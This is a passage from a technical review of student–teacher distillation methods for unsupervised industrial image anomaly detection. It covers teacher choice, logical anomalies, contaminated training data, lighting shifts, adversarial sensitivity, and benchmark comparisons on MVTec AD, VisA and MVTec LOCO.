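| Rotation, normal images only | 50.2% | 73.4% | 48.1% | 96.4% |
| Classification that included the anomalies | 89.4% | 91.5% | 100% | 99.7% |

The teachers in the last row were trained on labelled anomalies, so that row is an upper bound rather than a usable method. Autoencoder teachers, which Mai and colleagues tried on the first two datasets, scored between 51% and 58%.

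The classification teachers that worked well had mostly been trained on images that resembled the anomalies. The best teacher for cats and dogs was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains both animals, and the best one for apple leaves was trained on healthy and diseased leaves. An ImageNet classifier, the usual choice in industrial inspection, reached only 70.7% on the leaves. So choosing a good teacher may require some idea of what the anomalies will look like, even though training on normal data was supposed to remove that requirement.

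The choice of ImageNet classifier seems to matter less. Batzner and colleagues distilled EfficientAD's teacher from each of three, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.2 points on MVTec AD and 2.4 points on MVTec LOCO.

### Do brittle features detect more?

A network can make a poor teacher even when its features contain the information needed to tell classes apart. On CIFAR-10, Mai and colleagues also tried SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. A simple classifier using SimCLR's features identified the ten classes with 65% accuracy, higher than with any other teacher's features except those of the teacher trained on the CIFAR-10 labels. But as a teacher for anomaly detection, SimCLR reached only 51.8%.

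Mai and colleagues suggest that good teachers have "brittle" features, which change a lot when the image changes slightly. They attribute this to normal data being tightly packed along some directions of the feature space, where a small shift stands out. A defect that shifts a feature by 1 is easy to notice if that feature varies by 0.1 among normal images, but not if it varies by 10. Ignoring small image changes helps a classifier recognise a screw despite scratches and dust, but a defect detector has to respond to them.

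To measure brittleness, they compute the gradient of the student–teacher mismatch L with respect to the pixels of normal training images:

brittleness = (mean of ‖∇ₓL‖) / tr(Σ),

where tr(Σ) is the total variance of the differences between the two networks' outputs. Brittleness and AUROC were correlated on all four datasets, with coefficients between 0.74 and 0.98.

This evidence is weaker than the coefficients suggest. There were only four teachers for the X-rays and five for the leaves, each including the one trained on anomalies. On X-rays, the ImageNet teacher was almost as brittle as the teacher trained on anomalies (0.0038 compared with 0.0042), but it scored 76.4% while the other scored 99.7%. When a single CIFAR-10 class was normal, the rotation teacher trained on that class was less brittle than a random network but had a higher AUROC (85.4% compared with 60.1%).

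The brittleness measure also depends on the student. If the student's errors on normal images halve while the mismatch stays equally sensitive to pixel changes, measured brittleness doubles, even though the teacher is the same. Some of the correlation may therefore come from how well the students fit normal data. A better test would make one teacher more or less brittle without changing what it had learned to recognise.

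### Making defects stand out

In *Advancing Pre-trained Teacher*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) adapted an existing teacher instead of choosing a different one. They argue that ImageNet training teaches a network to distinguish kinds of object, whereas inspection requires distinguishing good from bad examples of one kind. Defective objects are also rare in ordinary photographs, so the network has had little chance to learn about them.

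The cosine distance between the teacher's features for normal and defective patches was measured on VisA at three levels of the network. All three teachers in the table have the same kind of reverse-distillation student.

| Teacher | Distance at each level | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13, 0.06, 0.05 | 81.3% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.43, 0.56, 0.62 | 96.2% |
| Pretrained, then adapted | 0.52, 0.63, 0.67 | 97.8% |

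The ranking supports the argument, but the distances are hard to interpret on their own because the table doesn't show how far apart normal patches are.

The adaptation uses artificial defects, made by pasting patches of foreign texture onto normal images. The pretrained network stays frozen, and a small added module changes its features F at each position to

F + w·Δ.

The gate w, between 0 and 1, estimates how likely the position is to be defective. It is computed by comparing F with 50 learned examples of normal features and 50 of abnormal ones. The residual Δ is F with each channel multiplied by a learned number between −1 and 1, so the module can at most double a channel or reduce it to zero. Training pushes the features of artificial defects away from normal features until their cosine similarity has fallen by 0.3. On normal patches w should be close to zero, which leaves the pretrained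 features almost unchanged.

In a second stage, Tang and colleagues freeze the adapted teacher and train the student on normal images only. They also add a loss that focuses on the ten positions where the student does worst, much like EfficientAD's hard feature loss. The ablation table separates the effects of the two changes, and its last column uses only the photographs from MVTec 3D-AD.

| Version | MVTec AD | VisA | MVTec 3D-AD |
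|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reverse distillation | 98.5% | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Adapted teacher | 99.3% | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| Hard loss for the student | 99.1% | 97.4% | 89.6% |
| Both | 99.5% | 98.1% | 90.6% |
| Gate w as the score, no student | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.2% |

Adapting the teacher helps on all three datasets, adding 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 points when the student is already trained with the hard loss. But the hard loss, which trains the student harder on normal images, gives more than half of the full gain even with the original teacher.

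The last row shows that the student is still necessary, because the gate learns to recognise artificial defects and generalises less well to real ones. Refining the teacher's features with ordinary contrastive learning, which pulls normal features together as well as pushing defects away, did much worse, at 61.2% on VisA. Tang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the artificial defects. Their module avoids most of the damage by leaving normal features alone.

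The module can only amplify differences that the frozen network's features already contain, because w and Δ depend on those features and, for the gate, on position. It can't detect a defect that leaves the features unchanged. Some defects barely appear in the photograph. In MVTec 3D-AD, certain defects alter an object's shape more than its appearance, and even the full method reaches only 71.2% on both cookies and potatoes. Depth scans would probably help more there than another teacher.

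### When every patch is normal

Logical anomalies can escape detection even when the teacher is sensitive to every scratch. *Normality Prior Guided Multi-Semantic Fusion Network for Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2025) shows a breakfast box from MVTec LOCO that is missing its banana chips and almonds. Each patch of such an image would still pass as normal, as *Revisiting Deep Feature Reconstruction for Logical and Structural Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2024) explains.

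If a detector's teacher and student both work on small patches, and every patch of an anomalous image also occurs in some normal image, the anomalous image can't score higher than the highest-scoring normal image. Each output depends only on its own patch, so both networks produce the same vectors as they do on the normal images, and every value in the anomaly map also occurs on a normal image. Adding more students or using a more sensitive teacher with the same receptive field doesn't remove this limit.

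Real logical anomalies don't meet this condition perfectly. For example, an extra pushpin may touch another one and create a few unusual patches. That probably explains why *Uninformed Students* does better than chance on logical anomalies in the results of Batzner and colleagues, who ran all the methods in this table on MVTec LOCO.

| Method | Logical anomalies | Structural anomalies |
|---|---|---|
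| *Uninformed Students* | 66.5% | 88.3% |
| AST | 79.7% | 87.1% |
| GCAD | 83.9% | 82.7% |
| EfficientAD, smaller version | 85.8% | 94.1% |
| EfficientAD, larger version | 86.8% | 94.7% |

AST's position codes may explain some of its lead over *Uninformed Students* on logical anomalies. GCAD extends *Uninformed Students* with a branch for the whole image. It gains 17.4 points on logical anomalies but loses 5.6 on structural ones.

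### Why the student also learns the autoencoder's mistakes

EfficientAD's teacher and student have receptive fields of only 33 × 33 pixels, so they have the same limit. Its autoencoder avoids this limit by reconstructing the teacher's features from a 64-number summary of the whole image. That summary can describe the usual arrangement of parts, but it has little capacity for arrangements that never occurred in training.

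In one category, a normal image shows a single cable between two connectors, at any height. When a test image contains a second cable, the autoencoder fails to reconstruct both cables. Comparing its output with the teacher's would reveal the extra cable, but it would also raise false alarms on normal images, because the autoencoder blurs fine patterns such as the background grid.

Doubling the student's output channels solves this. One half learns to predict the teacher's output as before, and the other half learns to predict the autoencoder's output, including its blur. The squared difference between this second half and the autoencoder's output gives a global anomaly map. The invented values below illustrate this for a single feature.

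| Position | Teacher | Autoencoder | Student's prediction of autoencoder | Teacher against autoencoder | Student against autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cable | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Background grid | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Second cable | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The student can learn the autoencoder's usual blur because it recurs on similar patches. But the student's receptive field is small, which is why the student–teacher comparison misses the extra cable. Within that field, the patch around the second cable looks like any other patch of cable, so the student predicts the autoencoder's usual output there. The autoencoder's actual output depends on the whole image, so it differs from the student's prediction, and this difference reveals the extra cable.

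EfficientAD averages this map with the student–teacher map after scaling both. Its larger version scores 20.3 points higher than *Uninformed Students* on logical anomalies and 6.4 points higher on structural ones. The autoencoder may not account for all of the 20.3 points, since the teacher and the training losses also differ, and the published ablations don't include a version without the autoencoder. The reasons to credit it are its mechanism and the results of GCAD, which also gained mainly on logical anomalies.

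### A second student for the whole image

Zhang, Suganuma and Okatani (2023), in *Contextual Affinity Distillation for Image Anomaly Detection*, reached a similar goal with reverse distillation. For ordinary reverse distillation, they report an AUROC of only 66.9% on the logical anomalies in MVTec LOCO, about the same as for *Uninformed Students*. Yet the deepest features of the reverse-distillation teacher, WideResNet50, have a receptive field wider than the image. A wide receptive field lets a feature depend on how the parts are arranged, but it doesn't ensure that a wrong arrangement will produce a large mismatch between teacher and student.

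The method keeps the ordinary student as a "local" student and adds a "global" one. The global student's bottleneck compresses the teacher's deepest features into one vector of 1,024 numbers for the whole image, instead of a grid of vectors. The global student then rebuilds all three levels of the teacher's features from that vector.

The global student also has a different loss. For each position i, Zhang and colleagues compute the cosine between the teacher's vector there and its vectors at all positions j, and convert these similarities into probabilities p_ij. They do the same for the student's vector at i, again comparing it with the teacher's vectors, to obtain q_ij. Training minimises

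Σ_j p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij),

averaged over positions and added over levels. This makes the student learn how each part of the image relates to the rest. The same quantity serves as the global anomaly score, and the detector adds the local and global maps after standardising them.

The pair reaches 81.2% on logical anomalies and 86.9% on structural ones, so the second student adds 14.3 points on logical anomalies without lowering the structural score. EfficientAD does better on both. The ablation measures localisation with the version of AU-PRO adapted to MVTec LOCO, integrated up to a 5% false positive rate.

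| Students | Logical | Structural |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.474 | 0.739 |
| Global, cosine loss | 0.693 | 0.547 |
| Both, cosine loss | 0.675 | 0.748 |
| Both, new loss for the global student | 0.707 | 0.754 |

Most of the improvement comes from having a global student, and the new loss adds a little. The single-vector bottleneck appears essential. Without it, the pair's mean over both kinds of anomaly drops from 0.730 to 0.607, the same as for the local student alone.

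Adding a global student can also make detection worse where arrangement matters less. On MVTec AD, where Zhang and colleagues counted 37 images as logical anomalies, it lowered the AUROC on structural anomalies from 98.6% to 95.5%. Detection of logical anomalies didn't improve either (91.4% without the global student, 90.6% with it), although their localisation did.

### A screw two millimetres too long

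Small violations of a rule about size or position remain hard to detect. Batzner and colleagues give the example of a screw that is two millimetres too long. Its head and thread look normal in every patch, so the student–teacher map is likely to miss it. The autoencoder reconstructs only the coarse layout, and an error of a few pixels at the tip may be no larger than its usual blur. Batzner and colleagues recommend conventional measurement techniques for such cases. Zhang and colleagues also found their global student insensitive to small defects. It also had trouble when a green cable replaced a blue one in the correct position.

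Coarser logical anomalies have become easier to detect with methods that represent the objects in an image explicitly. *SALAD* (Fucka, 2025) models maps of how images are composed and reports an AUROC of 96.1% on MVTec LOCO, compared with 90.7% for the larger version of EfficientAD. Learning the rules from only a few normal images is still exceptionally difficult, according to *ObjectCore* (Fucka, 2026), which pairs the objects in a test image with those in the most similar normal image.

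## What happens when training data are contaminated, conditions change or inputs are manipulated?

Most results so far come from detectors trained on clean images and tested under the same conditions, but a factory can't count on either. People who sort thousands of parts will let some defective ones into the training set, which lowers the scores of real defects. A technician may later replace a lamp, which can raise the scores of good parts. Someone who wants an anomaly to pass may also alter the input.

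### Defects in the training set

The student learns to match the teacher on all its training images, including, for example, a scratched part mislabelled as normal. In the infinite-width equation, the mismatch converges to zero for every training input, so the score misses the defect even if only one such image is mislabelled.

The student learns common patterns sooner, though. Suppose the training data contain 100 nearly identical normal patches and one scratch that resembles none of them. According to the same equation, the mismatch on the normal patches shrinks 100 times as fast as the mismatch on the scratch. When the mismatch on the normal patches falls below 1% of its initial size, the mismatch on the scratch is still at about 95%. Stopping early would preserve this difference, which would disappear with long enough training.

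Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolating to Harness*, added defective test images to the training set of MVTec AD to reach a contamination rate of 10%. They then tested reverse distillation, whose student rebuilds the teacher's features from a compressed code. The image-level AUROC was 0.972 when they removed the added images from the test set and 0.708 when they left them in.

The second figure implies that the student had memorised those images thoroughly. At 10% contamination, the training set contains roughly a third of the benchmark's defective images. If the other two thirds still have an AUROC of 0.972, the memorised third must have an AUROC of about 0.2 for the average to be 0.708. The memorised defects therefore usually scored lower than new images of good products, probably because the student had trained on those defects but not on the new images. AU-PRO fell much less, from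 0.916 to 0.901, so many memorised defects must still have stood out from the ordinary pixels around them.

Contamination can also make the threshold too high. Suppose 2% of the validation images have unnoticed defects and all of them score higher than the normal images. A threshold at the 99th percentile, intended to allow 1% false alarms, then falls in the middle of the defective images' scores, and the detector misses half of such defects even if it ranks every defective image above every normal one.

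### Training students on separate divisions

A student that has memorised one defect doesn't necessarily reproduce others. Liu and colleagues split the contaminated images of a product into two halves, trained a student on each, and turned the students' features back into pictures. Each student reproduced the defects from its own half but replaced those from the other half with something close to a normal surface, even when both halves contained the same type of defect. The evidence is a set of example pictures, so it doesn't show how often students replace unfamiliar defects this way.

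Their remedy, Cross-Division Distillation (CDD), uses this to train a single "global" student. At the start of each pass over the data, CDD ranks the training images by how well the global student matches the teacher on them, then forms two or three divisions. The best-matched images, which are probably normal, go into every division, and their share grows during training, up to half of the data. CDD splits the remaining images at random among the divisions and trains a separate student on each, starting from a copy of the global student.

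If a scratched nut is in division A, student A may learn to reproduce the scratch. Student B doesn't train on that nut during this pass, so it should output the features of plain metal. The global student receives the teacher's features for the scratched nut and learns to output B's features instead. With three divisions there are two candidate outputs, and CDD picks the one closer to the previous global student's output. On images that are probably normal, the global student also learns to match the teacher directly.

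The detector keeps only the global student, so inspection takes no longer than before. Training takes longer, about 45 minutes for the bottle category instead of nine.

The table gives image-level AUROC with 10% contamination on MVTec AD and 5% on VisA. "New" means the test set contains only anomalies absent from training, and "all" means it also contains the training anomalies.

| Detector | MVTec AD, new | MVTec AD, all | VisA, new | VisA, all |
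|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse distillation | 0.972 | 0.708 | 0.945 | 0.656 |
| With CDD | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.936 |
| Dinomaly | 0.989 | 0.704 | 0.973 | 0.721 |
| With CDD | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.976 |

CDD nearly removes the effect of memorisation but adds about one point or less on new anomalies. The more relevant column depends on the factory. A future part will never be an exact copy of a training image, but the same kind of defect may return in almost the same form.

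On MVTec AD, the divisions and the exchanged targets alone raise the AUROC of reverse distillation on all anomalies from 0.708 to 0.963, and the other parts of the method add only 0.008. Those parts help more on new anomalies, where they raise the AUROC from 0.967, slightly below that of ordinary reverse distillation, to 0.984.

CDD should work less well for defects that recur. A worn tool can leave nearly the same mark on many parts, and some of those parts will land in every division, so student B may reproduce the mark too. Liu and colleagues tested for this at 40% contamination by spreading each type of defect evenly across two divisions. The results were only slightly worse than when each type stayed in one division. But spreading the types out barely increased the similarity between defects in different divisions, so the experiment didn't include the near-duplicates a worn tool would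 produce.

### Leaving suspicious images out

In *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection*, Safarov, Park and colleagues (2026) try to identify the contaminated images and train without them. Their method, MeDS, first collects the teacher's feature vectors for all patches of all training images. It then draws 100 random samples, each containing 10% of the vectors. For every patch, it measures the distance to the nearest vector in each sample and averages the 100 distances.

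The small samples make rare patches stand out. If a scratch occurs only once, about 90 of the 100 samples lack its vector, and its nearest neighbour in those samples is some other kind of patch. If a normal patch has 50 near-copies, 99.5% of samples contain at least one of them. But if a defect has 20 near-copies, 88% of samples contain at least one, so the defect looks almost as ordinary as a normal patch. Safarov and colleagues prove that anomalous patches lie farther from the samples on average. Their proof assumes that a normal patch has at least as many neighbours as an anomalous one at every distance, which may not hold for a common defect.

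In the next stage, a student starts from random weights and learns to make its mismatch with the teacher equal to these average distances:

minimise ‖s_memory(x) − s(x)‖,

where s_memory(x) is the map of average distances for image x, and s(x) is the map of student–teacher mismatches. Ordinary training would push the mismatch towards zero everywhere. Here the target on a suspicious patch is a large mismatch, so the student isn't rewarded for copying the teacher there.

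The student then trains in the ordinary way on selected images. MeDS takes the highest value in each image's map and keeps the images for which it lies below

median + k × MAD,

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of these values from their median. The factor k rises from 0 to 1 during training. If the median is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.2, the cut-off rises from 1.0 to 1.2. Training therefore starts with the less suspicious half of the images and adds others as the student improves.

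Safarov and colleagues applied MeDS to Dinomaly and left the anomalies used in training in the MVTec AD test set. The table gives the image-level AUROC at each contamination rate.

| Detector | Clean | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, Dinomaly | 99.64% | 95.19% | 92.16% | 87.38% |
| MVTec AD, with MeDS | 99.37% | 99.49% | 99.31% | 99.16% |
| Real-IAD, Dinomaly | 92.39% | 91.38% | 89.97% | 87.78% |
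| Real-IAD, with MeDS | 92.34% | 92.36% | 92.08% | 90.99% |

The size of the gain at 40% on MVTec AD is a little uncertain, because the ablation table lists 90.45% for plain Dinomaly instead of 87.38%. Either way, most of the improvement in detection comes from the second stage. The average distances alone score 92.22% at this rate, and the student trained on them scores 98.76%. Training on the selected images adds only 0.4 points of AUROC but raises pixel-level average precision, which measures localisation, from 56.9% to 68.1%.

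Contamination of 40% is a severe stress test. If one in a hundred parts is defective, even an unsorted training set would contain only about 1% defects. The lowest contamination rate in these experiments was 2%, on VisA, where MeDS made almost no difference (97.27% compared with 97.35% for plain Dinomaly). On clean VisA data, MeDS performed 0.9 points worse. So a factory with fairly clean data may gain little from training with MeDS. It could still use the scores to decide which training images a person should check first. Safarov and colleagues also tested this use, with good results.

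The two studies found very different effects of contamination. With 10% contamination on MVTec AD and the training anomalies left in the test set, Safarov and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.2% for Dinomaly, while Liu and colleagues report 70.4%. Safarov and colleagues trained one model for all 15 categories, while Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each category, with 200 passes over its images. Making 200 passes over a few hundred images gives a model more opportunity to memorise each one, which probably explains much of the difference. Long training may therefore be risky when contamination is suspected.

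### A new lamp can look like a defect

A change of lighting alters the teacher's features. The student was not trained to predict the altered features, so the mismatch may rise even on a part with no defect. The score measures novelty of any kind, including new lighting, and the normal data contain no information about which kinds are harmless.

Muhamath (2026), in *ShiftSplit-AD*, tried to distinguish defects from changes in conditions. The detector has no student and instead compares each patch's features with the nearest normal features, but it has the same problem as student–teacher detectors in telling the two apart. Muhamath expected a change in conditions to affect many patches in a similar way and a defect to affect only a few, so the method removes the part of the differences that many patches share and scores the rest.

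On photographs of aircraft-engine blades taken under changed conditions, this raised the AUROC from 0.678 to 0.729. On four categories of MVTec AD without a change in conditions, it lowered the AUROC from 0.989 to 0.913. It also made one type of blade damage harder to detect (0.889 before, 0.780 after). Large defects affect many patches and glare may affect only a few, so shape doesn't reliably distinguish defects from glare.

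The photographs in *MVTec AD* show each product against a controlled background. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced these backgrounds with random textures and left the products and their defects unchanged. The performance of popular detectors fell by between 1.7 and 16 percentage points.

### Results on MVTec AD 2

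*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark that includes changes in lighting. It has more than 8,000 images of eight products, including transparent and overlapping objects, and some of the defects are extremely small. The best methods tested had an average AU-PRO below 60%. One hidden test set uses regular lighting and another shows the same scenes under varied lighting, so differences between the two sets come from the lighting. MVTec keeps the correct answers private and scores submissions on its own server.

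The table gives the pixel-level F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compiled these results in *SuperAD* to compare them with their own detector's.

| Detector | Regular lighting | Varied lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse distillation | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| RD++ | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| SuperAD | 47.8% | 43.2% |

All three student–teacher methods score poorly even under regular lighting, so lighting is not their main problem on this benchmark. But the change in lighting halves EfficientAD's score and lowers reverse distillation's by only about a tenth. On rice, EfficientAD drops from 15.0% to 0.5%. One possible reason for the difference between the methods is that reverse distillation compares only the direction of feature vectors, while EfficientAD's squared difference also depends on their length, which a brighter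 or darker image may change. The two methods also use different teachers, so this explanation needs a direct test.

SuperAD compares an image's DINOv2 features with those of 16 normal reference images per product, without using a student. Its lead is large, but Zhang and colleagues chose its threshold using labelled defects from the public test images, which helps the F1 score and isn't possible with normal data alone.

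More recent results give a different ranking. *CDGP* (2026) reports an image-level AUROC on MVTec AD 2 of 85.6% for EfficientAD and 74.3% for reverse distillation. It uses its own split of the images, so these figures aren't comparable with official results. Image-level AUROC also measures only how well a detector ranks images, so a detector can score well and still mark the wrong pixels or have a poor threshold.

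*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) measures how individual lighting conditions affect a related detector, which rebuilds a pretrained network's features from normal patterns in the image under inspection. Underexposure lowered its scores, while overexposure changed them little. Under the condition labelled "shift 1", image-level AUROC fell by 5.1 points for one version and 1.7 for another, but localisation fell by 4.3 points for the first and 9.3 for the second. These numbers come from a single training run and few normal images per condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

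### How a 1% false-alarm rate drifts

The AUROC in *Reproducing INP-Former* compares normal and defective images taken under the same lighting. If new lighting raises all the scores, the AUROC can stay high because the ranking may not change, but a fixed threshold could flag normal images as defective.

Suppose scores for normal samples follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for defects have mean 4 and the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms. Now suppose a new lamp shifts all scores by the same amount.

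| Change in all scores | False alarms | Defects caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 75% | 0.998 |
| 0 | 1% | 95% | 0.998 |
| +1 | 9% | 99.6% | 0.998 |
| +2 | 37% | over 99.9% | 0.998 |

A rise of two standard deviations causes many false alarms, which the operators will notice. A fall is more dangerous because the detector raises fewer alarms and seems to work better, while it misses five times as many defects as before.

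Muhamath measured a more extreme case on the bottles of MVTec AD. He set a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms on clean images, then added random noise to the images, and the detector flagged every normal bottle. Ranking also got worse, with the AUROC falling from 1.0 to 0.73 when normal and defective images received the same noise. The test used synthetic noise on one product and scored images by nearest-neighbour distance, so a student–teacher detector might drift by a different amount.

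The usual remedy is to collect new normal images after every change and reset the threshold. A conformal threshold, like the one in the robot monitor FIPER, needs at least 99 normal images to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. In the example above, resetting the threshold restores the original performance because normal and defective scores moved together. If the lamp instead raises normal scores by 2 and leaves defective scores unchanged, the new threshold is 4.33 and the detector catches only 37% of defects. The student then needs further training on images taken under the new lamp.

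A detector can also adjust itself to the test images as they arrive. *Test-Time Adaptation for Anomaly Segmentation via Topology-Aware Optimal Transport Chaining* (2026) reports consistent gains on MVTec AD over a fixed threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations, using two detectors that have no student network. But if a machine starts damaging every part, a detector that adapts to the test images may start classifying the damage as normal.

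### Deliberate manipulation

Images can change by accident, as when the lighting changes, but someone may also alter an image deliberately to control its score. An attacker with access to both the student and teacher networks could compute the gradient that Salehi and colleagues use to locate defects, then use it to make a defective part score low or a good part score high.

Resistance to random noise says little about resistance to such changes. For a small change δ to an image x, the score changes by approximately

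∇s(x) · δ,

where ∇s(x) is the gradient of the score. With random noise, most of the positive and negative contributions cancel. With a deliberate change, they can all push the score the same way. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values. If the score is equally sensitive to all of them, a deliberate change can have about 440 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size. The approximation fails for larger changes, and real sensitivities are uneven, so this number illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict any detector's AUROC under attack.

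The brittle features that Mai and colleagues linked to better defect detection could also make a detector easier to manipulate. Training the teacher to ignore small changes might protect the detector, but could also cause it to miss scratches.

How much deliberate manipulation matters depends on the application. On most production lines, nobody gains by disguising a scratch, and an outsider can't edit the camera's images. Someone who hides a firearm in a parcel has a motive, but would have to change how the parcel appears to the scanner, which is harder than changing pixels in a file. Someone with access to the training data could instead plant anomalies there. The experiments of Liu and colleagues modelled accidental contamination, but the student would memorise a planted anomaly in the same way, and the anomalies it memorised in those experiments scored lower than most good products.

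## How does the score compare with other detectors?

Simpler detectors score the pretrained features directly, without a student. Training a student is worthwhile only if the student–teacher discrepancy detects anomalies that those scores miss, or detects the same anomalies with less computation.

### The main rivals

PatchCore, by Karsten Roth and colleagues, is a standard nearest-neighbour detector. It keeps only a selection of the normal feature vectors (1% in the versions below) because searching all of them takes too long.

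Density models fit a probability distribution to the normal vectors and give high scores to improbable vectors. For a single Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the score is (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), so a deviation raises the score more in directions where normal vectors vary little. *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture* (2025) fits clusters and measures the distance to the nearest one.

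Deep ensembles, which use their members' disagreement as the score, need no reference network and are the main alternative to RND.

Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026), in *SubspaceAD*, use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which normal vectors vary most. They keep enough directions to cover 99% of the variance and score the part of a vector that these directions can't express:

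s(x) = ‖(x − μ) − CCᵀ(x − μ)‖²,

where the columns of C are the directions. A linear student that rebuilds the teacher's features from an equally small code, with the squared error as its loss, would learn the same subspace. SubspaceAD therefore amounts to reverse distillation with the simplest possible student, and it needs no gradient training.

The two-number example from reverse distillation shows how this differs from nearest neighbours. Suppose the normal features in training are (2, 2) and (3, 3). Both scores in the table are squared distances.

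| New feature vector | Nearest neighbour | Linear student |
|---|---|---|
| Good part, (2.4, 2.4) | 0.32 | 0 |
| Scratch, (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar part, (10, 10) | 98 | 0 |

The student interpolates between the two training examples, so it gives the new good part a score of zero. But it also extends the pattern to (10, 10), where the nearest-neighbour score is very high. A student can need fewer examples of normal variation, but it risks over-generalising. Nearest-neighbour search avoids that risk, but gives higher scores to good parts that the stored examples don't cover.

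### Thirty-two inspection tasks

Batzner and colleagues compared their detector, EfficientAD, with other detectors on the 15 products in MVTec AD, the 12 in VisA and the five in MVTec LOCO. The table gives each detector's image-level AUROC, along with its time per image and memory use on one type of graphics card.

| Detector | MVTec AD | VisA | MVTec LOCO | Mean | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
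| *Uninformed Students* | 93.2% | 94.6% | 77.4% | 88.4% | 75 ms | 1,077 MB |
| PatchCore | 98.7% | 94.3% | 80.3% | 91.1% | 32 ms | 637 MB + search |
| PatchCore, three networks | 99.3% | 97.7% | 79.4% | 92.1% | 148 ms | 1,335 MB + search |
| AST | 98.9% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 92.4% | 53 ms | 618 MB |
| EfficientAD, larger version | 99.1% | 98.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 4.5 ms | 161 MB |

The mean gives each benchmark equal weight, so the five LOCO products count as much as the 15 in MVTec AD. If every product counted equally, EfficientAD's lead over the basic PatchCore would shrink from 4.9 to 3.2 points, and PatchCore with three networks would overtake AST.

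*Uninformed Students* has the lowest mean in the table, so having a student is no advantage in itself. Comparing PatchCore with EfficientAD is more informative, because EfficientAD's teacher learned to reproduce the same WideResNet-101 features that the basic PatchCore searches. On MVTec AD, the smaller EfficientAD model scores 98.8% and PatchCore 98.7%, so the student adds almost nothing. EfficientAD leads by 3.2 points on VisA and by 9.3 points on the structural anomalies of MVTec LOCO.

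The student alone doesn't explain those gaps. EfficientAD also has an autoencoder and a teacher with small receptive fields, and the basic PatchCore works on slightly smaller images. PatchCore with three networks and larger images closes the gap on VisA, but not on MVTec LOCO.

The ranking is different for localisation. *Uninformed Students* has a mean AU-PRO of 89.7%, compared with 80.9% for PatchCore and 77.2% for AST, and the larger EfficientAD model reaches 93.3%. (For MVTec LOCO, this average uses the adjusted measure for logical anomalies.) Both leading methods have small receptive fields, which may partly explain their higher scores.

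### Choosing when to stop by looking at the test

Some published results come from detectors whose training length depended on the test images. Batzner and colleagues found this in SimpleNet, a detector that learns to recognise artificial disturbances in pretrained features. Its code evaluates the model on all the test images repeatedly during training, then reports the highest score. They also used a public software library's implementation of FastFlow, a normalising-flow detector, which used the test images to decide when to stop training for each product.

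Taking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If a detector's AUROC fluctuates around 98.5% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the best of 20 independent evaluations would average about 99.4%. Successive evaluations of one model are not independent, so the real gain would usually be smaller, but the best score is chosen separately for each product, so every product's result can be inflated.

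Batzner and colleagues turned this selection off for SimpleNet and FastFlow. SimpleNet's mean AUROC over the three benchmarks was then 87.9%, lower than that of *Uninformed Students*, and FastFlow's was 90.0%. When they applied the same selection to EfficientAD, it reached 99.8% on MVTec AD. Without it, the larger version of EfficientAD scores 99.1% and ranks behind PatchCore with three networks, at 99.3%, so tuning on the test images is enough to change which method comes first.

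They also stopped PatchCore from cropping every image to its centre. Nearly all defects in MVTec AD lie at least partly in that area, but defects in a factory may not. These corrections make the comparison fairer, although the people who ran it also developed the winning method.

### Nearest neighbours with newer features

The 32-task comparison dates from 2023 and 2024, and its detectors use older convolutional networks. *AnomalyDINO* (2024) applies nearest-neighbour search to the patch features of DINOv2, which is Dinomaly's teacher. The table compares three ways of scoring DINOv2 features, each using a separate model per product and all the normal training images. The first two rows come from Lendering and colleagues.

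| Detector | Score | MVTec AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyDINO | Distance to nearest neighbour | 99.5% | 97.6% |
| SubspaceAD | Distance to normal subspace | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Dinomaly | Mismatch with trained student | 99.7% | 98.9% |

The trained student, Dinomaly, is still ahead of SubspaceAD, by 0.2 points on MVTec AD and 0.7 on VisA. On VisA, Dinomaly ranks 1.1% of anomaly–normal pairs wrongly and SubspaceAD 1.8%. The detectors use different image sizes and versions of DINOv2, so the student may not explain the whole difference. Dinomaly2 scores higher still, even with one model for all products.

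Simple scores have a clearer advantage when normal images are scarce. SubspaceAD reaches 97.1% on MVTec AD and 93.2% on VisA using one normal image per product, plus 30 rotated copies of it for most products. *Uninformed Students*, using the full training set, scored lower on MVTec AD and slightly higher on VisA.

Newer features have not solved the problem of detecting logical anomalies. In *TMUAD* (2025), a memory of normal patches reaches 74.8% on MVTec LOCO with DINOv2 features, and 78.9% after adding features from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. PatchCore, which uses an older network, had already reached 80.3%. Searching patch by patch has the same limit as using students that see only small patches.

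A newer network isn't always better. *MATCH* (2026), a detector for products photographed from several angles, performs at least as well with WideResNet features as with features from a small version of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. It also needs less computation with WideResNet.

### Does the mismatch contain new information?

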